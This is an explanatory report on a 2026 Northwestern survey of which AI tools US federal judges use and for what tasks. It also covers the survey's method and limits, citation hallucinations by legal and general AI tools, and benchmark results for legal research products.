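# What US federal judges use AI for: the Northwestern survey of April 2026

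## The survey, the judges and the AI tools

In December 2025, researchers led by Northwestern University asked 502 randomly chosen US federal judges which artificial intelligence (AI) tools they use in their work and for which tasks. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve named products, but only 22.4% used any of them weekly or daily (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%.

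Daniel Linna, one of the two professors who led the study, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had used a random sample. Most of the survey's value comes from that sample, because judges who like AI give interviews and write articles about it, while a random sample also includes judges who have never used ChatGPT, provided they answer.

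### Four kinds of judge

The survey covered district, court of appeals, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. District judges run the federal trial courts. They hear civil and criminal cases, supervise the stages before trial, rule on evidence, instruct juries and sentence defendants. A party who loses can go to a court of appeals, where judges usually sit in threes and decide whether the trial court applied the law correctly. Appeals judges also hear appeals from federal agencies. According to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, the president nominates both district and appeals judges, and the Senate confirms them. They hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them.

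Magistrate and bankruptcy judges are officers of the district courts, and other federal judges appoint them, without the president or the Senate. A court's district judges appoint its magistrate judges by majority vote for renewable eight-year terms. Magistrate judges issue search and arrest warrants and decide on bail, so a magistrate judge is usually the first federal judicial officer a defendant sees after arrest, according to U.S. Courts. In most districts they also handle pretrial motions and hearings in civil cases, and they can try a civil case if every party consents. Only district judges hold felony trials. Bankruptcy judges hear only bankruptcy matters. The appeals judges of their region appoint them by majority vote for renewable 14-year terms.

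A judge's chambers are the judge's office and the people who work in it. The most important of those people for this subject are the law clerks, law school graduates, often recent ones, who research and draft for the judge. Some stay a year or two and others indefinitely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Staff Attorneys and Law Clerks*, they research the law, review the case record, write memoranda, propose opinions and orders, and discuss the analysis with the judge. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) also lists jury instructions and findings of fact among their writing assignments.

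These are largely the same tasks that the survey asked about. When a judge gets a first draft from AI, it often replaces a clerk's work. A judge who truthfully answers "I don't use AI in my work" may still sign an order that a clerk researched with AI. The survey asked separately about AI use by other people in chambers, but the judges answered that question too.

The number of clerks a judge has depends on the kind of judge and the court. *Judges' Chambers Suites*, an undated copy of federal courthouse design standards, allots three clerks' offices to an appeals judge, two to a district judge and one each to a magistrate or bankruptcy judge. Actual staffing can be higher, as in the Middle District of Florida, where district judges generally have three clerks and magistrate judges two. Bankruptcy judges generally have one clerk, according to NALP's *Beyond Article III Courts* (2021), a clerkship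 guide from a legal careers association. By subtraction from the published percentages, five of the 108 judges who answered the survey's question about chambers rules chose "No one works in my chambers."

The researchers left out the nine Supreme Court justices and the nine judges of the Court of International Trade because samples from such small groups would not have been representative. They also left out specialised courts such as the Court of Federal Claims, but counted the judges of the territorial courts in Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands as district judges.

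A larger gap is that the survey excluded judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which judges with life appointments may take fewer cases. These judges, who are 65 or over, handle about 20% of the district and appellate caseload by one of the judiciary's own estimates, and about 15% of the federal courts' workload according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*. The survey also did not cover state judges, who make up most of the judges in the country.

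### How the researchers drew the sample and asked the questions

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so the researchers built one. They took the names of bankruptcy judges from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and checked them against court websites. They found magistrate judges in the *Almanac of the Federal Judiciary*, and most of the district and appeals judges in the Federal Judicial Center's biographical directory. The list had 1,738 active judges as of August 2025.

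The researchers used stratified random sampling, drawing about 29% of each kind of judge separately from this list. They gave each judge a random number between 0 and 1, to 15 decimal places, and worked down from the highest number in each group until they had enough. Drawing within groups keeps the mix in the sample close to the mix on the list. A single draw from all 1,738 could by chance have included too few appeals judges, for example.

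| Kind of judge | On the list | Drawn for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 319 | 92 |
| Magistrate | 612 | 177 |
| District | 630 | 182 |
| Court of appeals | 177 | 51 |
| Total | 1,738 | 502 |

One of the judges drawn turned out to have left office, and the next in the random order for that group took the place.

On 1 December 2025, the researchers emailed the 502 judges to tell them that a survey was coming, since research on web surveys indicates that advance notice can raise the number of replies. About 24 hours later they sent the online questionnaire, which they had designed to take about five minutes. They sent reminders after one week, after two weeks, and on the day before the survey closed on 19 December.

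Most of the findings come from two of the survey's questions. For the tools question (1.1), judges reported how often they use each of twelve named AI products at work: daily, weekly, monthly, rarely or never. For the tasks question (1.3), they ticked all that applied in a list of fourteen tasks, from legal research to making decisions, plus "Other" and "I don't use AI in my work." Further questions covered other people in chambers, training, chambers rules, AI use outside work and the judge's general outlook, and several allowed free comments.

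The form required an email address, partly to catch duplicate replies, so the judges were not anonymous to the researchers. The researchers promised to publish the results in a way that would not identify anyone.

Of the 112 replies, 100 were complete. Eight more were complete except for the email field, which a technical fault had blocked. The last four were ordinary emails from judges who wrote that they do not use AI in their work and answered nothing else. The percentages are therefore based on different numbers of judges. The tools question has 112 respondents, which is possible only if the four emails count as "never." The tasks question has 110, and the questions on chambers rules and outlook have 108. Only six of the 112 replies came from court of appeals judges.

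### The authors, the sponsors and Judge Rodriguez

Linna, who teaches law and computer science at Northwestern, led the study with V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer science professor there. Their co-authors are Northwestern undergraduate Anika Jaitley, Northwestern law student Siyu Tao and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas. The paper acknowledges support from Northwestern's Law and Technology Initiative, its Security & AI Lab and its Buffett Institute for Global Affairs. The New York City Bar Association collaborated through its task force on AI. Harut Minasian, who co-chairs the task force's subcommittee on the judiciary, co-led the survey, according to *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), a notice from his law firm, Paul, Weiss. Rodriguez also sits on that subcommittee.

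Rodriguez is an unusual co-author because he is a federal judge himself and one of the better-known users of AI among them. He usually starts preparing for a hearing by having an AI tool turn the filings into a timeline of the case, as Wu describes in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). Rodriguez (2026) has written about testing such tools in his chambers to summarise evidence and draft factual findings. He also co-founded JAIC, a group of judges concerned with AI. The founders who spoke to Axios for *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) presented education as the remedy for AI errors in court filings. Rodriguez and his co-authors similarly interpret their survey results as a sign of unmet demand for training.

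That is a reason to read the paper's interpretations with some care, but not much of a reason to doubt the counts. Only the Northwestern researchers had access to the survey system and the raw answers. Rodriguez and the other outside collaborators received aggregate tables and charts, and individual answers with identifying details removed. The questionnaire's welcome page named Linna, Subrahmanian and the New York City Bar Association but not Rodriguez, so nothing on it would have led a judge to expect a colleague to see the answers.

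The study came out on 30 March 2026, though its title page is dated April 2026. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) described it as published in the *Sedona Conference Journal*, the journal of a legal research institute. The title page lists it as forthcoming in volume 27, with the page number blank. It is unclear whether the journal has since issued a final text, and the figures being cited match the preprint. A final version should correct at least one error in the preprint, whose limitations section swaps the response rates of magistrate and district judges. The main table gives them correctly.

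### How the tools produce an answer

Six of the twelve products are general AI tools, assistants that anyone can use for almost anything: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The other six are legal AI tools, built for legal work: CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research (both from Thomson Reuters), Protégé or Lexis+ AI (from LexisNexis), Vincent AI, Harvey and Legora. The two groups are labeled "General AI" and "AI for Law" in the survey. Lawyers and judges had been searching the Westlaw and Lexis case databases for decades before either had an AI feature.

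All twelve are generative AI, which Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* defines as AI that generates new content in response to a prompt, meaning the user's question or instruction. Each is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model answers a question by producing a likely next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until the answer is finished.

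A general AI tool that answers from the model alone does not look anything up. This is a particular problem in law because a citation to an American case has a rigid form: two parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviated title, a page and a year. A model trained on many citations can produce a new one in perfect form whether or not the case exists. AI output that states something false or invented as fact is usually called a hallucination. One responding judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the story is evidence about this kind of error but not about any particular product.

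Legal AI tools reduce this risk mainly through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model answers from them. If a judge asks whether a debtor in bankruptcy can keep a car, the system searches the publisher's library for the passages of cases and statutes that best match the question. It gives the model those passages along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them, normally with links to the sources. Because the citations come from a library of real decisions, the cases are far more likely to exist.

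The model can still get a real case wrong. Jaitley and colleagues write that access to a case library helps a tool avoid fake cases, but that other errors are harder to eliminate, such as a wrong summary of a case's holding (the point of law the court decided). The search can also miss the decision that matters or return one that a later court has overruled. One judge said in the survey that on Lexis or Westlaw "I can trust them to find real cases." That trust is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to whether the tool's answer is correct.

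The survey's two classes of AI tool also overlap, because general tools can retrieve documents before they answer. Several responding judges mentioned reading the Gemini answer above their Google results, and one said a law clerk uses only AI that cites its sources, such as Gemini. But Gemini searches the open web, where a blog post about a case may rank above the case itself, whereas a legal publisher's tool searches a collection that editors maintain.

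Uploading documents is a separate concern, because a judge's files can include sealed filings, medical records and unfinished rulings. Rodriguez advises judges and lawyers to be cautious about giving confidential information to a generative AI tool, and to make sure first that the provider has adequate cybersecurity and does not train its model on nonpublic data.

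## What counts as using AI

The share of responding judges who use AI depends on what counts as use. When asked about tools, 61.6% reported using at least one of the twelve products. When asked about tasks, only 49.1% named one they use AI for, and the other 50.9% ticked "I don't use AI in my work." Only 22.4% reported using AI every week.

| What the judge reported | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
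| Uses at least one listed product, however rarely | 69 of 112 | 61.6% |
| Uses AI for at least one task | 54 of 110 | 49.1% |
| Uses a listed product at least monthly | 47 of 112 | 42.0% |
| Uses a listed product at least weekly | 25 of 112 | 22.4% |
| Uses a listed product daily | 6 of 112 | 5.4% |

For the tools question, Jaitley and colleagues classed each judge by the product he or she uses most often. A judge who uses ChatGPT monthly and Westlaw's AI research weekly is therefore a weekly user. By this method 5.4% were daily users, 17.0% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rare users, while 38.4% answered "never" for every product. (Strictly, 25 of 112 is 22.3%. The published 22.4% comes from adding two rounded percentages.)

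The claim that most judges use AI depends on the 22 who answered "rarely." The question set no time period and did not define "rarely," so a judge who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could reasonably have chosen either "rarely" or "never." Bloomberg Government reported the figure as the share who had used a tool "at least once," which fits the question's wording. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* makes AI use sound more like a habit. Northwestern Engineering's phrase, "broad adoption," is also generous, since only 25 of the 69 users use any of these tools in a typical week.

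The paper's executive summary also mixes up two of these measures. It puts the share of judges who reported not using AI at all in their work at about 38%, but that is the share who had never used a listed product. When judges could state directly that they don't use AI in their work, 51% said so.

### Fifteen contradictory replies

Fifteen judges reported using a listed product but then ticked "I don't use AI in my work" on the tasks question. Seven of them had given their frequency of use as "rarely," five as "monthly" and three as "weekly." They account for the difference between the 69 judges who use a product and the 54 who named a task.

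The figures are consistent only if the two judges who did not answer the tasks question had never used a product. In that case, every judge who named a task had also used one of the twelve products. The two were probably among the four who replied by email, since the online form required an answer to both questions.

Counting the four judges who emailed as "never" is a small problem, because they did not answer product by product. Of the 56 judges recorded as not using AI in their work, 15 had reported using a product, so one or more of the four might have reported one too. Leaving the four out would raise the 61.6% to 63.9%.

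Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the fifteen contradictory replies come from oversight, infrequent use, or both. Infrequent use is a good explanation for the seven respondents who had answered "rarely," since someone who has tried Copilot twice can honestly say "I don't use AI in my work." It is a weaker explanation for the five monthly users, and it does not explain the replies of the three weekly users.

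The format of the questions probably contributed, since judges had to give a separate answer for each product on the tools question but got a checklist on the tasks question. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers asked 4,581 US adults about bad experiences, such as a health insurer refusing them coverage. A random half got a checklist, and the other half got a separate yes-or-no question for each experience. The share reporting an experience was on average 8 percentage points higher with separate questions. Pew's researchers concluded that people given the checklist were leaving out real experiences, because people had little reason to invent such things and some reason to hide them.

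The judges' checklist had fourteen tasks and "Other" before the option for not using AI. Although a hurried judge who saw no obvious match could have skipped to that option, skimming better explains why a judge would leave a task unticked than why a judge who uses AI would report not using it. In Pew's experiment, only 1% of the people who got a checklist ticked "none of these."

Some of the fifteen may not think of a Westlaw feature as AI. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, a Westlaw executive says the company had used AI for more than a decade to find answers that its editors had already written. The newer feature writes a new answer to each question, and its tab is the default home page for subscribers whose version includes it. A judge with that version can type a question in the usual place and get a generated answer without deciding to try AI.

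The survey's wording weakens this explanation. The option read "Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research," which labels the product as AI, and the question about tasks came almost immediately afterwards. A judge would have had to accept that label in one answer and drop it soon afterwards. That is possible, since people do not always use a questionnaire's terms consistently, but it is less plausible than if the option had read only "Westlaw."

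Some judges may also have taken "my work" to mean deciding cases, though the paper does not raise this possibility. One judge who ticked "Other" reported using ChatGPT to learn about the technology but not "in my work." Another who ticked "Other" uses Copilot for work tasks unrelated to deciding cases, such as finding historical background on a country before a visiting jurist's talk. Their answers exclude them from the fifteen, but a judge with the same habits could easily have chosen "I don't use AI in my work." This would explain a weekly user's denial better than forgetfulness does.

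The published results don't show which products the fifteen had reported, so they can't establish the cause. The label would be the likely cause if most had reported only Westlaw, while the meaning of "work" would be more likely if most had reported ChatGPT or Copilot. The Northwestern researchers have the individual answers and could check.

### The products

Westlaw's AI research had the most users, followed by ChatGPT. The table gives the share of all 112 judges who use each product, first at any frequency and then at least weekly.

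| Product | Type | Any use | Weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research | Legal | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | General | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | Legal | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Copilot | General | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | General | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | Legal | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Grok | General | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity | General | 2.7% | 0 |
| Claude | General | 0.9% | 0 |
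| Vincent AI | Legal | 0.9% | 0 |
| Harvey | Legal | 0 | 0 |
| Legora | Legal | 0 | 0 |

The share of respondents who use Westlaw's AI research happens to equal the share who have never used any listed product, at 38.4%.

Judges tend to use legal AI tools more often than general ones. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported that 5.4% of judges use a legal tool daily and 9.8% weekly, against 0.9% and 9.8% for general tools. The difference is all in daily use, and only six judges use a legal tool daily. All six use Westlaw's AI research, and one of them also uses Gemini every day. About a third of the judges who use Westlaw's AI research do so at least weekly, compared with five of the 32 who use ChatGPT.

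Of the 25 judges who use AI at least weekly, 17 use a legal tool that often and 12 use a general one, so only four use both kinds at least weekly. The other eight who use general tools that often don't use legal tools as regularly.

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer legal tools because they know the vendors and consider the products reliable. Access is probably at least as important. According to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025), a contract with the federal courts' administrative office gave more than 25,000 legal professionals the option of using Westlaw's generative AI version and CoCounsel. But some judges described limited access. One wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools "are basically nil" and said they used what was available through Westlaw. Another wanted to use AI on Lexis or Westlaw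 but said that it was not yet allowed. The zeros for Harvey and Legora are therefore weak evidence of what judges would think of those products if their courts supplied them.

The rows for Westlaw and CoCounsel may also overlap. Thomson Reuters sells its AI research feature as part of "Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel," and it also sells CoCounsel separately. A judge who types questions into the Westlaw feature could tick either option, or both. This doesn't affect the 61.6%, which counts each judge once, but it makes the ranking of individual products less exact.

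### A survey without a definition of AI

Jaitley and colleagues chose not to define artificial intelligence for the judges. They started from a list of products and added open questions to catch anything else. They acknowledge that judges may have read the term too broadly or too narrowly, depending on whether they count spellcheck, text prediction or a feature inside a research database as AI.

Leaving "AI" undefined was sensible for the tools question, because that question listed specific tools, and judges can say whether they have used ChatGPT without a definition of AI. The lack of a definition matters more for the tasks question, where each judge had to decide what "AI" covered, and for the questions about other people in chambers and about use outside work.

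Other surveys have also found more AI use when they ask about specific products. Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024 whether they had used a product with AI in the past week, and 36% said yes. When it asked about six common kinds of product, including weather apps, navigation apps and streaming services, 99% had used at least one (Maese, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*). The gap among judges is much smaller, probably because Gallup's list included products, such as weather apps, that do not have "AI" in their names.

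The wording of a survey question can change the result even when behaviour stays the same. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services." In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" instead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the new question, because firms could now report AI used in areas such as marketing and finance. The Northwestern survey's phrase "in your work as a judge" similarly leaves it unclear whether speeches, correspondence and background reading count.

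A broad definition of AI would have made the survey nearly useless. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines that Rodriguez co-wrote, defines AI as "computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence." By that definition, almost every federal judge probably uses AI, because even an ordinary search on Westlaw Edge would count. Thomson Reuters (2019) called Westlaw Edge an "AI-driven" search platform and announced that it would reach all users in the federal judiciary in early 2020.

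Generative AI, meaning AI that creates new content in response to a prompt, would have been a more useful category, and at least one judge assumed the researchers meant this. But the judges' comments include several cases that would have been hard to classify even with this definition.

This judge gave the example of text prediction. A phone or email program that suggests the end of a sentence may work much like a chatbot, but the user hasn't asked it anything and usually accepts only a few words at a time. Read strictly, the definition excludes text prediction because there is no prompt. Someone interested in how the technology works might still include it, but someone worried about invented cases in rulings has little reason to.

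Another judge reported weekly use of Speechify, which reads text aloud and turns speech into text. The guidelines' definition of generative AI covers sound, and a synthetic voice is new sound, but the words come from the original document. The survey's list of tasks includes transcription, so turning a dictated note into text would count as AI use, but no listed task covers having a brief read aloud.

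Google searches probably affect the numbers more, because so many people make them. One judge, asked about other uses of AI at work, mentioned an occasional Google search and a look at Gemini "when it pops up." This fits the definition, since the search serves as the prompt and Gemini writes a new answer, but the judge was looking for web pages, not an AI answer. Another judge who does the same thing might have answered "never" for Gemini. Gemini's 15.2% therefore includes both judges who open it deliberately and judges who read what appears above their search results, and it may leave out many of the second group.

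The same uncertainty affects AI use outside work, where the survey offered no list of products. 38.0% of judges reported daily or weekly use outside work, well above the figure for work, and 25.9% said "never." Several weekly users mentioned only Google searches or the AI answers that come with them. Some judges who said "never" presumably see those AI answers too.

One judge reported using no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on "research findings." This judge is not a user on any of the survey's measures, and calling him or her one would stretch the word. The judge did not say whether the findings related to a case. If they did, getting them through a spouse would not remove the problem that Dixon and colleagues describe, in which a judge relies on outside information that the parties have had no chance to answer. The survey could detect AI material that came through a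 law clerk, at least if the judge knew about it, but it had no question about family members.

Some of these cases lead judges to underreport their AI use and others to overreport it, but unnoticed use seems more common than exaggerated use. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee six weeks before the survey that legal research tools now included AI functions. As more of these tools include AI, judges will find it harder to say whether they have used it, so "never" will become a less reliable answer.

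### How many tasks each judge named

Most of the judges who use AI named only one task. Of the 110 judges who answered the tasks question, 28 (25.5%) named one task, 10 (9.1%) named two, 7 (6.5%) named three and 9 (8.2%) named four or more.

These percentages, like those for the individual tasks, are shares of everyone who answered, including the 56 judges who said they do not use AI. Law360 missed this when it reported that 30% of the judges who use AI use it mostly for legal research. The 33 judges who use it for legal research are 30% of all 110 respondents and 61% of the 54 who named a task. The question also did not cover how often a judge uses AI for each task or which use is the main one.

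Nine judges, a sixth of the users, ticked at least four tasks each. Together they made at least 36 ticks, against 69 from the other 45 users, so they account for at least a third of all ticks. They may also have made most of the ticks for the rarer tasks, some of which only two or three judges reported.

A judge who ticked many tasks is not necessarily a heavy user of AI, because the tasks overlap. A judge who has CoCounsel summarise a deposition could tick "review documents," "summarize text or audio" and "analyze text or audio," or just one of them. Pew's experiment suggests that the ranking of the tasks is more reliable than their exact percentages, since the ranking of answers hardly changed between the checklist and the separate questions. Pew also found that people slightly favoured the first item on a checklist over the last, by about 3 points on average. Document review was listed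 first on the judges' checklist and legal research second, but an effect of that size would not explain legal research's lead.

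## Legal research

Legal research means finding and reading the statutes, court rules and precedents that govern a question. Precedents are earlier decisions that a court must follow or may find persuasive. Legal research is separate from searching the record, which consists of the filings, exhibits and transcripts in one particular case. For example, a judge might search the record for what a witness said, then do legal research to find out whether the rules allow a jury to hear it.

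Of 110 judges, 33 (30.0%) reported using AI for legal research, about twice as many as reported using it for document review, the next most common task. A larger share, 39.8%, reported that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, though judges don't always know what their clerks do. That figure is 9.8 percentage points higher, or about a third higher, not 9.8% higher as Jaitley and colleagues write. Legal research was the most common single task, but slightly more judges (31.8%) had used AI for at least one of the four kinds of document work that the researchers combined into one category.

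In the survey, 43 judges (38.4%) reported using Westlaw's AI research product, but only 33 reported using AI for legal research. At least ten judges therefore use an AI research product but didn't report using AI for research. The real number is probably higher, because some of the 33 may use only other tools, such as ChatGPT.

The fifteen judges who reported a product and then ticked "I don't use AI in my work" could account for all ten. But some judges may also use Westlaw's AI for other things. One likes its summary of a case's "negative treatment," the later decisions that criticised the case or declined to follow it. Another wrote that people in chambers may occasionally use it to spot AI-written briefs.

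Some judges also seem to distinguish research from the reading that comes before it. Under "Other," one described using AI "like a treatise, before beginning legal research." Another wrote that their use "might be described as" legal research. If these judges left the research box empty, the 30.0% figure is a little low, but the published results don't show which other boxes they ticked.

### One query, step by step

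Suppose a plaintiff misses the deadline for delivering a lawsuit to the defendant and has no good excuse. The federal rules require a judge to extend the deadline if the plaintiff shows good cause, and the judge wants to know whether she may also extend it without good cause.

A judge or law clerk types a legal question as an ordinary sentence and chooses which courts' law to search. The choice matters because a regional court of appeals binds only the district courts in its own region. A district judge may find a decision from another region's court of appeals persuasive but is free to reject it.

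The system then looks for passages that resemble the question. CoCounsel searches Westlaw and Practical Law, which more than 1,500 attorney editors maintain, according to Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots*. For this question, a good search would find the text of the rule, an appeals court decision from the judge's region and several trial court rulings. It might also find decisions about other deadlines, because they use many of the same words.

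The language model uses these passages to write perhaps a few paragraphs. They might state that the judge has discretion and list the factors courts consider, with links to the decisions.

The judge or clerk then has to open each linked case and read enough to see whether the court decided the point or only mentioned it in passing. They also have to check that no later court has overruled the decision and that it binds their own court. Judges who use AI told Wu that most tools link directly to the laws and cases they cite, which makes checking easier. But the links lead only to what the tool found, so a careful clerk will also run an ordinary search for anything it missed.

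AI saves time mostly in finding the first relevant case. Judges and clerks who still read the cases spend as long reading them as they did before.

A judge also has to decide what to do with a correct answer. Rodriguez (2025), in *Judging AI*, calls tools with access to legal databases "merely starting points." He writes that he may not be inclined to follow the majority of nonbinding decisions, even if a tool correctly reports which way they go.

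### How far judges lean on the answer

In their comments, the judges described several levels of reliance on AI. The lightest is using it to write search queries. One judge's chambers "just use the Lexis tool to formulate queries." A bad query wastes some time, but people still read the results and decide what the law is.

More judges described using AI to learn the basics of an unfamiliar field. One wrote that people in chambers get an initial summary of the issue from AI before they start research on Westlaw or Lexis. Another chambers uses AI for background on a body of law or on facts, such as controlled substances or investigative techniques, but not for citations to specific cases. A wrong summary can still misdirect the research, but the judge or clerk has a chance to notice the error during the reading that follows.

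Other judges use AI to find the authority itself. One uses it only for "a pretty broad, open-ended question," to steer toward the right precedent. Another discusses with staff how AI might help when conventional research "isn't turning up results," but insists that they verify everything. Using AI at that point is sensible, but it is also when a general chatbot is most likely to invent something. Conventional research sometimes finds no case because none exists, and a language model can still write a plausible citation.

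Of the uses described in the comments, asking AI for the answer relies on it most. One judge sometimes suggests in brainstorming sessions that AI could provide "a first cut at the answer." Another looks up how AI would answer questions that are "very ancillary to the core issues" in a case, and reports that the clerks sometimes use it for deeper research.

Some judges use software to check legal research that someone has already done. One checks citations with WestCheck, a program that predates generative AI. Others use AI to check citations in the briefs that lawyers file. Even a judge who was "very concerned" about AI in the judiciary was considering using it to make sure that the cases cited in filings are real.

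These comments were optional, so they show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

An AI tool can cite a case that doesn't exist, or cite a real case for something the court never decided. An invented case is easy to catch, because anyone who looks up the citation will find nothing or a case with a different name. If the case is real but misdescribed, the link works, so the only way to catch the error is to read the decision.

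The law clerk's test memo, in which 10 of the 11 cited cases were fake, was far worse than the typical result. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its number. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%.

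All of these rates are well below 10 in 11. The clerk may have used an old or weak tool, or her question may have been so narrow that few real cases existed. A judge is also much less likely to tell a survey about an AI memo whose 11 cases are all real. The memo shows that a tool can fail this badly, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The experiment was safe because the clerk had already finished her own memo.

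Retrieval from a legal database helps much more with invented cases than with misdescribed ones, because a model can copy a case's name and number but has more trouble extracting what the court decided. A judicial opinion contains the losing side's arguments, rules the court rejected, and sometimes a dissent. A passage from any of these can look like the court's ruling out of context. The search also selects passages that resemble the question, and even a close match may not answer it.

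In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gave the example of asking an AI tool from Westlaw or Lexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions. According to the defender, the case itself contains no such ruling.

AI tools can also cite real statutes that don't support their answers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's AI survey tool on which states allow officials to recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. The tool named 21 states that were not on the official list, and only one of them belonged there. For the other 20, it relied on real laws about something else, such as deductions for child support or the recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, so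 checking that the links worked would not have revealed the errors.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case, which is close to what a good clerk already checks.

A third error is omission. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates mistakes in the output from authorities that the output omits. A reader can catch a misquotation by checking the source, but checking every link will not reveal a controlling decision that the search missed. Someone has to do the research again to find it, which is the strongest reason to treat an AI answer as a starting point.

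AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and had AI models look for them. All but one of the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. The models did worst on wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers, so a court with Westlaw access would have an advantage.

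A judge could use such a checker to screen briefs, since looking up a false alarm takes little time. One responding judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at once, doubted they would notice a fake case in a brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. A checker would help that judge even if it missed a third of the errors, but judges should still read the cases that decide a ruling.

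### What the accuracy tests show

The best-known test of legal AI tools dates from 2024 and is now old. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found errors in 17% to 33% of queries. These errors include any answer that was incorrect or lacked support in its sources, though people sometimes take the figure as the rate of fake cases. Williams gives an error rate of 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on questions about case law, so the legal tools were already much better.

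Both companies told Wu that their tools have improved significantly since then, and that users can check the answers through the links provided. The improvement is plausible, given how quickly language models have advanced. The links do let users check the answers, but this doesn't refute the finding, because a link helps only if the user follows it and reads what is there. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted not checking points of law that came from one of Westlaw's AI tools.

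The most encouraging newer results come from *VLAIR*, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them, as did lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

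The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers' shorter style of answer may explain part of the gap, because it could leave out elements the graders were looking for. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, especially where an answer depended on context or on judgment in combining sources.

ChatGPT, which could search the web, was 80% accurate when it gave an answer, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products' remaining advantage was the quality of their sources, where they led by 6 points. Better sources matter a great deal to a judge, but they don't make the answer itself more likely to be right. The usual advice to judges, that legal tools are safe and general ones are not, therefore looks too simple.

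Of the four products tested, only ChatGPT was on the survey's list. The companies that supply most judges were missing from the benchmark, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. The vendor may have done badly, but a market leader also has little to gain from publishing a result that is only as good as a small competitor's.

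The 2026 test by Afane and colleagues included Westlaw and Lexis, and both did poorly. The researchers used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and took the correct answers from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

| System | Answers correct | "Yes" answers that were correct | True "yes" cases found |
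|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. For example, it listed 49 states as offering an alternative way to calculate eligibility for benefits, when the official list had 38. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers to a set of 24 questions changed, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

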